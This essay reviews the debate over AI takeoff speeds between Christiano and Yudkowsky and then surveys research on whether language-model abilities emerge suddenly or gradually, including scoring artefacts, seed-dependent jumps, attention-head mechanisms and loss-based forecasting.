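The case for gradual progress comes mainly from Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that it's easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI will come first and already transform the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his concrete prediction that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. That would leave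 some time to test AI systems just below human level and to involve governments. Even this growth would be much faster than any mainstream view predicts, as *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since chimpanzees are our close relatives but have almost no technology. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for making technology or doing science, so simple changes could have made them much better at both. A search can make gradual progress on what it optimises and sudden progress on something else. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. When it does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies optimise for usefulness, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements early.

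The 2018 reply *my thoughts on takeoff speeds* disagrees, citing humans' rapid rise as evidence of cliffs, even though evolution can only take small steps. It adds that a search for the steepest direction is more likely to find a cliff than a search that wanders, so optimising intelligence directly could make sudden change more likely. But it doubts that AI developers do this, since they mostly work with narrow substitutes for intelligence, and it treats evolution as only weak evidence for sudden progress. A commenter defends Christiano by arguing that evolution began selecting for general intelligence very late and then made fast but possibly continuous progress.

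The essay's inference from rapid change to cliffs is doubtful. About seven million years of intermediate forms, or 350,000 generations of 20 years, separate chimpanzee-like ancestors from modern humans. To quadruple in that time, the brain had to grow by an average of only 0.0004% per generation. The change was fast by geological standards but could have been very gradual from one generation to the next. Abilities may have changed less evenly than brain size, but we can't tell that from the speed of the whole transition.

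Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's main opponent in this debate, puts more weight on generality. Selection for making handaxes and outwitting other humans produced brains that could also, much later, build nuclear plants. If AI has a similar threshold, a small change in design could bring many abilities at once.

He also argues that progress can be gradual on the right measure and still surprise people. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a paper in a minor journal in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, but the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200, even though the growth rate is the same.

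### Sudden abilities and a steady loss

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare the loss with what the models can do. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly above a certain scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps might come from how answers are scored. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, then raising the chance of getting each token right from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the score from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

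Any pass mark can make gradual improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score, a log s + b, that rises gradually with a model's scale s. If a test records only whether the score has passed a threshold, its result jumps from 0 to 1.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found something similar in 19 real models. Their scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations, then rose sharply. A linear fit to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' performance at every intermediate step of the problems, but not at the final step.

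But scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in networks' internal representations.

Some of these jumps depend on luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds on additions of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that succeeded and another that did poorly. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Anyone who trained only one model of each size could mistake this for a sharp threshold. The runs still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by its highest loss on any token,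 a continuous measure.

They found the same split in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last layers in 80 different ways and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the mixture was questions, some runs learned to give valid answers and others scored near zero. When more than 20% was questions, all 80 runs learned to give valid answers. A model three times the size did so with only 10%.

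Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the mechanism in ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. When the models had to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing of the jump varied between runs. It came earlier on average in larger models, and some of the smallest never made it.

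Each jump coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint from before the jump recovered most of the new ability.

This looks more like a plateau than a trap, at least in the runs that succeeded. Baherwani and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a task where each output bit was the parity of three of the 16 input bits. The loss stayed level for long stretches and dropped each time the network learned another output bit. When they biased the network's attention towards the right inputs, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. With 32 input bits and subsets of intermediate size, unaided networks didn't learn the task. We can't tell from the experiments whether more training would have helped a run that never acquired an ability.

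Many sudden gains can add up to a smooth loss curve. If a model learns a thousand equally important skills at a thousand different moments, each gain accounts for only a thousandth of the total drop in loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such gains by breaking down the loss by individual example and by direction in parameter space. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, examples with similar loss curves involved the same digit position. Breaking down the loss by direction as well revealed when the model learned to carry a digit.

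Models can also gain and lose abilities during pre-training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that models switched repeatedly between different ways of generalising while their results on ten common datasets stayed stable. The switching appeared even when the models were scored by probabilities.

The loss may still help predict when new abilities will appear. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an argument by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues that abilities follow pre-training loss more closely than model size, and often appear once the loss falls below a threshold. But forecasters would have to know the threshold before any model had crossed it. Zhao and colleagues add that a forecast must predict both how likely a run is to acquire an ability and how well the successful runs will do. Estimating that likelihood takes many training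 runs at each size, which would be too expensive for the largest models.
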